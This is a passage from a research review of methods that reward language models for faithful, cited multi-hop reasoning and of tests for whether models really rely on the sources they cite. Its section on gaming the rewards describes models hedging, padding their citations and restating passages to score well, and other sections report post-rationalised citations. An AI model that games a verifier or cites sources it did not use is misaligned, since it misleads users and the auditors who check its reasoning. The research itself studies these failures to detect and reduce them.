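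The checks catch errors that an answer score misses. One question is about the average income in the home country of the creator of *MacGruder and Loud*, an American television series. The untrained model found the creator, Aaron Spelling, but confused him with someone else and concluded that he was English. It then took the American income figure from a document that wasn't on its list and gave the correct answer, $59,039. It failed all four checks. After training, the model went from Spelling to his American nationality to the income figure, with a document for each.

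#### Results at 7 billion parameters

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 questions from three multi-hop datasets. For the 7B model, the table shows the percentage of exact answers and the percentage of traces that the judge accepted as faithful.

| Training | MuSiQue, exact | Faithful | HotpotQA, exact | Faithful | 2WikiMultihopQA, exact | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
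| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 83.4 | 62.7 | 79.0 |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 94.8 | 76.5 | 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 | 83.9 | 64.1 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 96.8 |

Faithfulness on MuSiQue rose from 58.5% to 83.9%, about the level of GPT-5-mini with the same prompt (83.4%), and the answers improved as well. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions lowered both scores on MuSiQue.

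Very little of the improvement came from rewarding faithfulness. Without the judge's reward, the model reached 82.0% on MuSiQue, so that reward added about two of the 25 points. Rewards for the answer, the format and the list of documents, all of which a program can calculate, were enough for the rest. The judge's reward helped on all three datasets but made training 23% slower.

The gains carried over only partly to questions the model hadn't trained on. On MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles, the share of faithful traces rose from 19.0% to 48.7%.

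#### Five templates

Liu and colleagues repeated the training with fields removed. These are the 7B model's MuSiQue scores with the full reward, and its average output length over all three datasets.

| Fields | Exact, untrained | Exact, trained | Faithful, untrained | Faithful, trained | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, documents, reasoning, answer | 35.8 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 83.9 | 145 |
| Documents, reasoning, answer | 34.2 | 51.3 | 66.2 | 82.5 | 89 |
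| Plan, reasoning, answer | 39.1 | 51.9 | 68.5 | 84.6 | 153 |
| Reasoning, answer | 38.4 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 83.2 | 98 |
| Answer | 31.4 | 50.0 | – | – | 11 |

The exact-answer scores are comparable between rows, but the faithfulness scores aren't, since a template with fewer fields gives the judge fewer things to check. On MuSiQue, a model trained to give only the answer did almost as well as one trained to write out everything. The full template had a much larger advantage on 2WikiMultihopQA (78.2% against 60.3%). The extra fields hurt the smallest model (half a billion parameters), which answered 23.9% of MuSiQue questions correctly with the answer-only template and none with any of the others.

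#### The same judge in training and testing

Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the faithfulness reward in training and also graded the test. The two scores differ slightly, since the reward averages the four checks and the test score is a separate overall verdict. Still, a model that had learned to write what this judge scores highly would do well on both.

To test the judge, two annotators applied the four checks to 500 MuSiQue traces from the trained 7B model. They agreed with the judge 93.0% of the time on average (Cohen's kappa 0.78). Pass rates were also close. For example, the judge passed 80.0% of the traces on whether the documents support the claims, and the annotators passed 78.4%. This suggests the judge wasn't badly inflating the trained model's scores, but the annotators didn't check the untrained model's traces, so they can't confirm how large the improvement was. Agreement was lowest, at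 90.0%, on whether the reasoning stays within its list of documents, which a program could check by comparing two sets of numbers.

The judge graded the models trained without its reward nearly as highly, which offers some further reassurance.

### FaithRL: resuming from the last supported sentence

CRAFT gives one score to the whole response, so GRPO rewards or penalises every token in it equally. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, try to direct the reward to the sentence that deserves it. They used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, whose reasoning is often much worse than their answers. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that the article supported 67.4% of the time, but only 6.0% of its traces contained no unsupported sentences. Training with an outcome reward increased the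 share of supported answers but reduced the share of traces without unsupported sentences.

Their method, FaithRL, works in two ways. The first is to let the model try again:

1. The model writes a trace, and a verifier compares each sentence with the passages. The verifier is HHEM-2.1, a hallucination detector from the company Vectara.
2. At the first unsupported sentence, a program cuts the trace and keeps everything before it.
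3. The model continues from there and finishes a second trace.
4. Both traces go into the GRPO group. If the first has no unsupported sentence, the model instead writes another from the beginning.

Suppose a trace for the Mills question correctly states that he was born in Deptford, then claims that Deptford is in Kent on the River Medway, and ends with the wrong answer. The model resumes after the first sentence and this time identifies the river as the Thames. If the first trace earns −1 and the second +1, the shared opening gets an average reward of 0, while the rewards for the two continuations differ by 2. Training then changes the model's behaviour at the point where the traces diverge.

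The second way is to reward each sentence directly. If the answer is correct, a supported sentence gets +1 and an unsupported one gets −1, before penalties for repetition. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1, including those in supported sentences. Li and Ng's method, FSPO, instead encourages supported sentences even when the answer is wrong. This seems fairer when a trace goes wrong only at the end, but it also rewards accurate statements that don't help reach the answer.

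Nie and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The table gives averages over five question sets. Accuracy is the answer's F1 score, and "supported" is the percentage of answers that a judge found faithful to the passages.

| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B, accuracy | Supported | Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy | Supported | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
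| None | 44.9 | 66.2 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 69.3 | 90.1 |
| Outcome reward | 38.7 | 77.3 | 63.7 | 80.0 | 69.9 | 81.8 |
| FSPO | 54.2 | 69.5 | 61.5 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 90.2 |
| FaithRL | 62.3 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 91.5 |

FaithRL has the best average in every column, but the outcome-reward baseline looks weak. It lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy, even though it rewarded only accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, the baseline's traces averaged about 1,800 tokens in training, close to the 2,048 limit, while FaithRL's averaged about 230. FaithRL also penalises repeated phrases, and the baseline may have done worse because, without this penalty, its traces became long and repetitive.

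The reasoning also improved. In NewsQA traces with correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B, which had not supplied the reward, judged whether the sentences were supported. Resampling seems to matter most. Without it, the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers dropped from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the untrained model's share.

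Nie and colleagues also asked whether an unsupported sentence does any harm if the answer is correct. They collected traces that had correct answers but contained unsupported sentences, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions to tempt the model into the same mistake. The DeepSeek model failed on 59.5% of them and Qwen3-1.7B on 48.8%. These rates are hard to interpret because the researchers told GPT-5.2 to add distractors and kept only the hardest of every five questions. Questions written in the same way about supported sentences would have been a useful control. On the questions GPT-5.2 wrote, the outcome-trained DeepSeek model gave supported answers 52.9% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the untrained model and 65.5% for FaithRL.

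### MedAgent-R1: no credit for an answer with unsupported claims

In CRAFT and FaithRL, a response with an unsupported claim can still earn most of the reward for a correct answer. MedAgent-R1 gives such a response none of that reward. Its agent searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, reasoning between searches. It then summarizes its evidence before giving an answer. Each claim in the summary should cite a numbered search result.

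An entailment model scores how strongly each claim's own citations support it, from 0 to 1, and takes the best score if there are several. A claim without a citation scores 0. The reward is

- reward = answer × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × searches

The gate is 1 if every claim scores above 0.7, and 0 if any claim doesn't. Support is the average of the claims' scores when the gate is open and −0.5 when it is closed. Relevance is the share of searches that returned something related to the query, and the last term is the number of searches divided by eight, up to a maximum of 1. For an agent that makes three relevant searches:

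| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every claim supported (average score 0.9) | 1.61 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported (average score 0.9) | 0.61 |
| Correct answer, one claim unsupported | −0.09 |

A wrong answer with supported claims receives a higher reward than a correct one with a single unsupported claim. This was chosen deliberately for medicine, where a doctor might act on the explanation as well as the answer. In one case, both the outcome-trained agent and the gated one recommended metformin with empagliflozin for a man with diabetes who had had a heart attack. The outcome-trained agent added, without a citation, that a trial of empagliflozin had shown 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The trial had shown 14% fewer of those events and 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths. The gated agent looked up the trial and reported the figure correctly.

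The table compares versions of the 7B agent. Unsupported claims include those without a citation. Coverage is an F1 score for how well the agent's claims match those doctors thought a good summary should contain.

| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Outcome reward | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |
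| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

The gate reduced unsupported claims from 12.8% to 4.7% without lowering accuracy. These tests were graded by GPT-5.5, not by the entailment model that supplied the reward. Two doctors checked 300 claims and found that 29.9% of the outcome-trained agent's claims were unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the gated agent's. On a separate set of simulated consultations, the gated agent scored 64.5 out of 100 for safety and the outcome-trained agent scored 51.3. When search results were irrelevant, the gated agent's accuracy fell to 58.5%, about 11 points below the outcome-trained agent's, so it depended more on what it found.

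The reward covers only the evidence summary, so unsupported claims in the agent's thoughts between searches don't close the gate. The method therefore trains the agent to write a well-cited justification, but not to support its claims elsewhere in the trace. Like REVEAL's annotators, the entailment model checks one source at a time, so the gate could close on a well-supported claim that needs two search results. The agent would do better to state each fact separately.

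### CaRR: rewarding a complete chain of evidence

Search agents on the open web have no marked passages, so a program can't compare their citations with a list. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, derive the standard from the question itself. Their method, CaRR, has a language model break the question into single facts with blanks for the names the agent has to find. The Mills question would become "George Mills was born in [place]" and "[place] is near [body of water]". A fact counts if it passes three tests:

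1. The agent's final response names everything that belongs in the blanks.
2. The web pages it cites support the completed fact.
3. The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

A correct answer gets a reward of 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how its share of facts that count compares with that of the best response in the group. A wrong answer gets 0. An agent that replies "River Thames" without mentioning Deptford would get 0.7, and one that names Deptford and cites a page for each fact would get 1.

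Zhang and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Across four search benchmarks, the smaller agent averaged 32.8% accuracy with CaRR and 27.8% with an outcome reward, while the larger averaged 38.2% and 35.6%. The gap was wider when the agents could search for longer. With twice the context length it had in training, the larger agent averaged 43.0% with CaRR and 37.0% with the outcome reward. Confirming each link probably helps more when the agent can keep searching.

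### How models game these rewards

A reward for supported claims is only a rough measure of good reasoning, and training tends to raise the reward in ways that don't improve the reasoning. The simplest way to avoid unsupported claims is to make fewer claims, or vaguer ones. MedAgent-R1's support score is an average over the claims the agent makes, so two safe claims can score as well as ten useful ones. An empty summary gets the same −0.5 as an unsupported one, but this only rules out making no claims at all. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on support, the agent began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about a point. At the normal weight they found no sign of this. The gated agent named slightly more medical terms per sentence than the outcome-trained one and covered more of the claims the doctors wanted. CaRR deals with the problem more directly, because each fact the agent leaves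 out lowers its score.

CRAFT's smallest model may be an example of the same behaviour. With two of the templates, it got no answers exactly right, yet the judge accepted 84% to 92% of its traces as faithful. CRAFT rewards faithfulness even when the answer is wrong, so a model too weak to answer correctly could still earn that reward, perhaps by writing little that the judge could fault.

An agent can also raise its score by citing more sources. When only the best of several citations counts, as in MedAgent-R1, an extra citation can raise the score but never lower it. Chen and colleagues respond with the small penalty for each search, which limits how many results the agent has to cite, but the agent can still attach all of them to every claim. Removing the penalty made little difference, with unsupported claims rising from 4.7% to 5.8%. CaRR reads at most 20 of the web addresses an agent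 cites. CRAFT gives a list of documents full marks only if it exactly matches the marked passages, and half marks if it overlaps with them. A model that is unsure of the right passages can therefore list every passage and be certain of 0.5.

If each supported sentence earns a reward, a model can also earn rewards by repeating what the passages say. Nie and colleagues show a training trace in which the model is asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier. The model keeps restating, in slightly different words, who directed each film and that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentions the directors' birth years, 1921 and 1955, only once, misreads 1921 as the start of a career, and never compares the two. Nearly every sentence is supported, but the trace doesn't answer the question.

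FaithRL penalizes repetition by comparing each new sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the two mean nearly the same thing, the new sentence's reward drops by 0.2 for each time the model has returned to that earlier sentence, to a minimum of zero. An earlier version of the rule added up penalties for every similar sentence, but it punished long traces too heavily. The current rule still has a drawback for step-level attribution, because a trace sometimes needs to restate a fact before drawing a conclusion from it. However, a single restatement loses little reward, and the penalty improved the DeepSeek model's average accuracy by about a point.

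An agent could exploit CaRR in a related way, by filling in the blanks with things that satisfy some of the facts but have nothing to do with its answer. For example, many footballers were born near rivers, and a page about any of them would support the statement that a footballer was born near a river. The third test removes the reward for this by requiring each fact to connect to the answer.

The hardest problem to rule out is that a model learns to score well with its verifier without supporting its steps better. Chen and colleagues took the most precautions. They used a different model for grading and had doctors check the grades. They also trained the agent with three different entailment models, and its coverage score stayed between 79.5 and 82.6. They compared the agent's search queries with its answers to check whether it was putting the answer in the query so that the results would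 repeat it. The two were hardly more similar than before reinforcement learning (0.41 against 0.38). CRAFT's only precaution is a human check of its judge. GRACE used two judges, but both have ties to the reward model's training data, so its gains are harder to trust than those of MedAgent-R1.

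## Whether the model relied on the source it cites

Suppose a trace states that George Mills was born in Deptford and cites passage 1, which gives the same birthplace. The step would get full marks for support. Many readers would go further and assume that the model learned the birthplace from passage 1. That assumption depends on an argument:

1. Passage 1 supports the step.
2. Passage 1 was in the input when the model wrote the step.
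3. The model attached passage 1's number to the step.
4. So the model took the step from passage 1.

The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true, because the model may have produced the birthplace from memory and then cited a passage that matches, or taken the fact from a different passage. In many formats the tag follows the sentence, so the model generates the claim before the citation. Starting the step with "According to passage 1" reverses the order, but the model can still fill in the rest from memory.

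Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then attaches a source. They call a citation faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. One testable consequence is that if adding irrelevant material to the input doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change the citation either.

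### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. It is far larger than most models studied in this field. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia.

1. The model answered a question from five passages and marked the statements that it cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
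2. The researchers copied one of these statements to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement.

| Passage that received the words | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

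These rates cover only cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer, which it did 63% to 70% of the time.

The paper summarises the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. That figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited under one condition, not the share of its ordinary citations that were post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes inserting the words doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

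### The 2026 reproduction

An altered passage might attract a citation for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing control, a run with the same passages but without the planted words:

- attributable rate = share of claims citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The researchers required Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

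The main test used passages that the model had received but not cited. Its control rate is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original input and the model then repeats its original answer. The control rate was 0.2% for passages taken from other questions.

The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages it was already citing. The fact that it cited the passage in 58 of the 69 cases with the words therefore does not show post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the right claim, the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

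Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The table gives the attributable rates, in percent, for the main test.

| Dataset | Untrained Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
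| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. The paper's figure of about one unfaithful citation in seven fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven.

None of the agents had a reliably lower rate than the untrained model. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The study could detect changes of about 7 points, so it would probably have detected a halving of the rate on Natural Questions but could have missed a smaller improvement. This result is unsurprising because the rewards never depend on which passage the agent cites.

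The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers switched off the multi-turn searching that the agents had learned and gave every model the same five passages, which may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions. They also didn't test a model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the study can't isolate the effect of the reward.

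### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap, but the new control explains none of it, since it subtracts nothing from the 14.0%. Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the old statement didn't reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers. If the same share of answers contained all the misplaced citations, leaving out the other answers would raise the 14.0% to between 19% and 23%. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer, instead of only on the matching claim, would raise it to at most 30%.

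The rest of the gap must come from differences between the experiments. They used different models, and Wallat and colleagues planted words in passages that Command R+ had rated relevant, which were probably more likely to be cited. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the right one, whereas Qwen had to replace the correct citation with the wrong one. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The low rate on RAGTruth also shows how much the result depends on the questions, so neither figure should be quoted as a general rate.

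### What the planting test detects

The test is better evidence of how a model chooses its citation than of where its answer came from. Qwen may well have read the Ledger article and answered from it, then chosen the passage number by matching words. In that case, it would fail the test even though its original citation was faithful. The test would also pass a model that answered from memory and then carefully looked for a passage that really supported its answer.

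Khan and Bhuyan mention another possible explanation. Their prompt tells the model to use only the supplied passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words, so the model may just be following the prompt clumsily when it cites that passage. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

Experiments on a model's internal state support the idea that choosing a citation is partly separate from finding the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied intermediate results from one run to the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of adding a citation. Copying the results for the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the tendency to cite, even though both runs used the same question.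 The model seems to encode whether the document mentions the entity in the question, and this influences whether it cites. The internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

The experiment tested only one model, with one short document at a time, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. The two processes could overlap more than the experiment shows.

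### Three ways to test the steps of a trace

The planting studies tested citations in finished answers. Reasoning traces have more places where reliance can fail, because the model may write a step without using the source cited there, or may reach its answer without using the earlier steps.

#### Redacting the cited text

The trace format in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, in which each step contains one claim and the text spans it cites, comes with an audit. A verifier estimates the probability that the claim is supported, once with the full input (*p*₁) and once with the cited spans replaced by "[REDACTED]" (*p*₀). If *o* is the confidence that the model stated for the step, the audit compares two quantities:

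- required evidence = *D*(*o*, *p*₀)
- observed evidence = *D*(*p*₁, *p*₀)

Here *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), which measures in bits how far apart the probabilities *a* and *b* are. The audit flags a step if the observed evidence is less than the required evidence.

Suppose the model outputs Mills's birthplace with a confidence of 0.9, and the verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.05 when passage 1 is redacted. The required evidence is 3.4 bits. If the verifier's probability with the full input is 0.95, the observed evidence is 3.8 bits and the step passes. If that probability is 0.60, the observed evidence is 1.7 bits and the audit flags the step.

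Suppose another passage also gives the birthplace. Redacting passage 1 might then lower the verifier's probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. The required evidence would be 0.017 bits and the observed evidence 0.001, so the audit would flag a step whose citation is good. A verifier that has memorized the birthplace could cause the same false alarm. The formula also treats a fall in probability the same as a rise. If reading the passage lowered the probability from 0.50 to 0.01, the observed evidence would be 0.92 bits against a required 0.53, and a contradicted claim would pass the audit. The verifier's separate "contradicted" label should catch this.

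On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.3% of questions correctly when its trace passed the audit and 61.5% when it didn't. Only 21.1% of traces passed, partly because each had to pass under each of four ways of removing the evidence.

However, the probabilities come from the verifier, and the model that wrote the trace never sees the redacted text. The audit therefore tests whether the cited spans are needed to justify the step. The paper acknowledges that a post-rationalised step can pass easily. To test reliance, a developer would have to measure how the redaction affects the model that wrote the step.

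#### Scores between steps

AttriCoT makes that measurement. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the prompt and the trace into units, such as sentences, and remove one at a time. After each removal, the original model calculates how probable it finds every later unit. A linear model then gives each pair of units a score:

- log probability of unit *t* = baseline + sum of the scores of the earlier units that are present

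In the basic version, an earlier unit's score is the drop in a step's average log probability per token when that unit is removed. Suppose the step "Deptford lies on the south bank of the River Thames" has an average log probability of −0.2 with the full context. If removing passage 2 lowers it to −1.5, the passage gets a score of 1.3. If the value falls only to −0.25, the score is 0.05, and the model would have been almost as likely to write the sentence without the passage. We would expect a score this low if the fact came from memory. The model doesn't have to generate new text for scoring, so a prompt and trace with 25 units need only 25 extra calculations.

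The researchers tested the scores on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They removed the units that a method ranked as most important and measured how much less probable the later text became. AttriCoT's rankings produced a larger drop than those of other methods on almost every combination of model and dataset.

In a comparison directly relevant to provenance tags, the researchers also asked each model to rank the earlier units that mattered for each part of its own output. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, these rankings scored 40% to 54% as high as AttriCoT's. The evaluation somewhat favours AttriCoT because both work by removing text, and the models had not been trained to tag their steps. Even so, a model's own account of what it relied on seems to be a poor substitute for measuring that reliance.

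AttriCoT can show that a sentence depended on an earlier one, but not what the model would have written without it, because it scores only the words already in the trace. Its basic version also misses redundant sources. If two passages both place Deptford on the Thames, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores. The five test sets covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic but included no retrieved passages, so AttriCoT's value for checking citations is untested.

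Nie and colleagues used a similar approach to find the chain of sentences behind an answer. They first looked for the sentence in the trace whose removal made the answer least predictable. They then did the same for that sentence, and continued back to the passages.

#### Tracing back through a conversation

In long conversations with an agent, a claim may depend on a summary of a search result from many turns earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An ordinary attribution method pointed to the previous turn, which confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. The claim actually came from an earlier decision about eligibility, which combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record the agent had looked up.

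Tokengeist finds such chains by repeating the attribution:

1. It scores all earlier turns for their influence on the claim, usually from the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones.
2. It keeps the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If one of them is the agent's own message, it repeats the process for that message. If one is a tool result, it goes back to the turn in which the agent called the tool.
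4. It stops at text from the user or the system, or after eight rounds.

In airline and retail conversations, repeating the attribution raised the share of original sources it found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based methods.

These scores measure agreement with reference graphs that language models drew up with some human review, not with the true causes of the agent's output. Tokengeist can also read a transcript that a different model wrote, as it did with the airline and retail conversations from GPT-4.1. That makes it usable with closed models, but the attention weights then come from the model that reads the transcript, not the one that wrote it. A version that used only text similarity, without attention weights, still found 76.5% of the sources, so much of the task is evidently finding where a piece of information appears in the transcript. This helps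 an auditor, who can open the turns it finds, but it doesn't prove that the agent relied on them. Tokengeist also treats each turn as a whole, so it doesn't separate the steps within one trace.

### Evidence from reasoning steps

The closest test of citations inside a trace comes from video. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (*Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, 2026) trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to cite a rectangle and a time span for each reasoning step. They blacked out the cited areas and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out equal-sized areas elsewhere in the same frames.

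| Area blacked out | CLEVRER (simulated collisions) | NExT-QA (real videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited areas | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Same-size areas elsewhere | 4.5% | 2.1% |

On CLEVRER, the answers depended more on the cited rectangles than on other areas, but on NExT-QA there was hardly any such effect. The usual check tests whether the cited rectangles contain what the step names. They usually did on both datasets, so a developer who ran only that check would have missed the difference between them.

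The effect on NExT-QA may be small because the model does not use the cited area, or because it uses the area but finds the same content elsewhere when it is missing. A citation covered two frames, while the people and objects it named were visible in about 14 of 16. When the researchers blacked them out in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers changed, compared with 5.5% for the control, so this repetition across frames explains part of the small effect.

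Text has the same problem, because search results often repeat a fact. A fair test of the Deptford step would remove every sentence that puts Deptford on the Thames and compare the effect with that of removing unrelated sentences of the same length. Even a large effect wouldn't show that the model used the written steps to reach its answer. On CLEVRER, models that wrote no reasoning depended on the same evidence.

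A model can also rely on a source without mentioning it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts events from news articles. In 23% of the cases where removing an article strongly affected the forecast, the reasoning stayed the same. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives a worked example in which an answer cited exactly the two documents it should have. Removing the retrieved documents one at a time showed that seven uncited documents affected the answer or its citations, while one of the cited documents had little effect.

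It is unclear how these findings carry over to larger models. Some experiments from 2023 found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found the opposite when models tracked four boxes that swapped places, a task they couldn't do without writing out the steps. Larger models were more likely to follow a wrong step that the researchers had inserted. The kind of task may explain the disagreement. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models rely more on their reasoning when they have less stored knowledge of the fact in question. If so, a large model's written reasoning might shape its answer to a question about an unfamiliar document but have little effect on its answer about a famous footballer. These studies concern how much the answer depends on the steps, so they leave open how much the steps depend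 on their sources.

### When support is enough

One reply is that a reader who only wants to check a fact doesn't need to know where the model got it. If passage 1 gives Deptford as Mills's birthplace and the passage is reliable, the claim is justified. People often remember a fact first and look up a reference afterwards, and readers still value the reference. Systems that attach sources to finished answers do the same openly.

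This reply seems right for checking a single fact, but it is weaker when the sources disagree. A model that starts from its own answer may cite the one passage that agrees with it and ignore two that don't. The citation passes a support check, but a reader who opens only that passage won't learn of the conflict.

Reliance matters more when the question is about the system. A developer might test a model on Wikipedia questions and then use it on a company's private files. If the model answered the test questions from memory, its well-supported citations are weak evidence of how it will handle documents it has never seen. Reliance also determines which answers to reconsider after someone corrects or withdraws a document. Answers that relied on the document may change even if they didn't cite it, while answers that only cited it may stay the same.

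Finding the cause of a mistake also requires knowing which source the model relied on. If a model misreads a passage, a search for supporting text may return nothing, because no passage supports the false claim. *ContextCite* (2024) points out that a method that measures influence would still find the misread passage.

An auditor who treats a trace as a record of how an agent reached a decision also needs evidence of reliance. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use traces this way test and report whether the traces reflect what the model relied on. In medicine or law, a user may need evidence both that the cited guideline supports the recommendation and that the recommendation would have changed if the guideline had been different.
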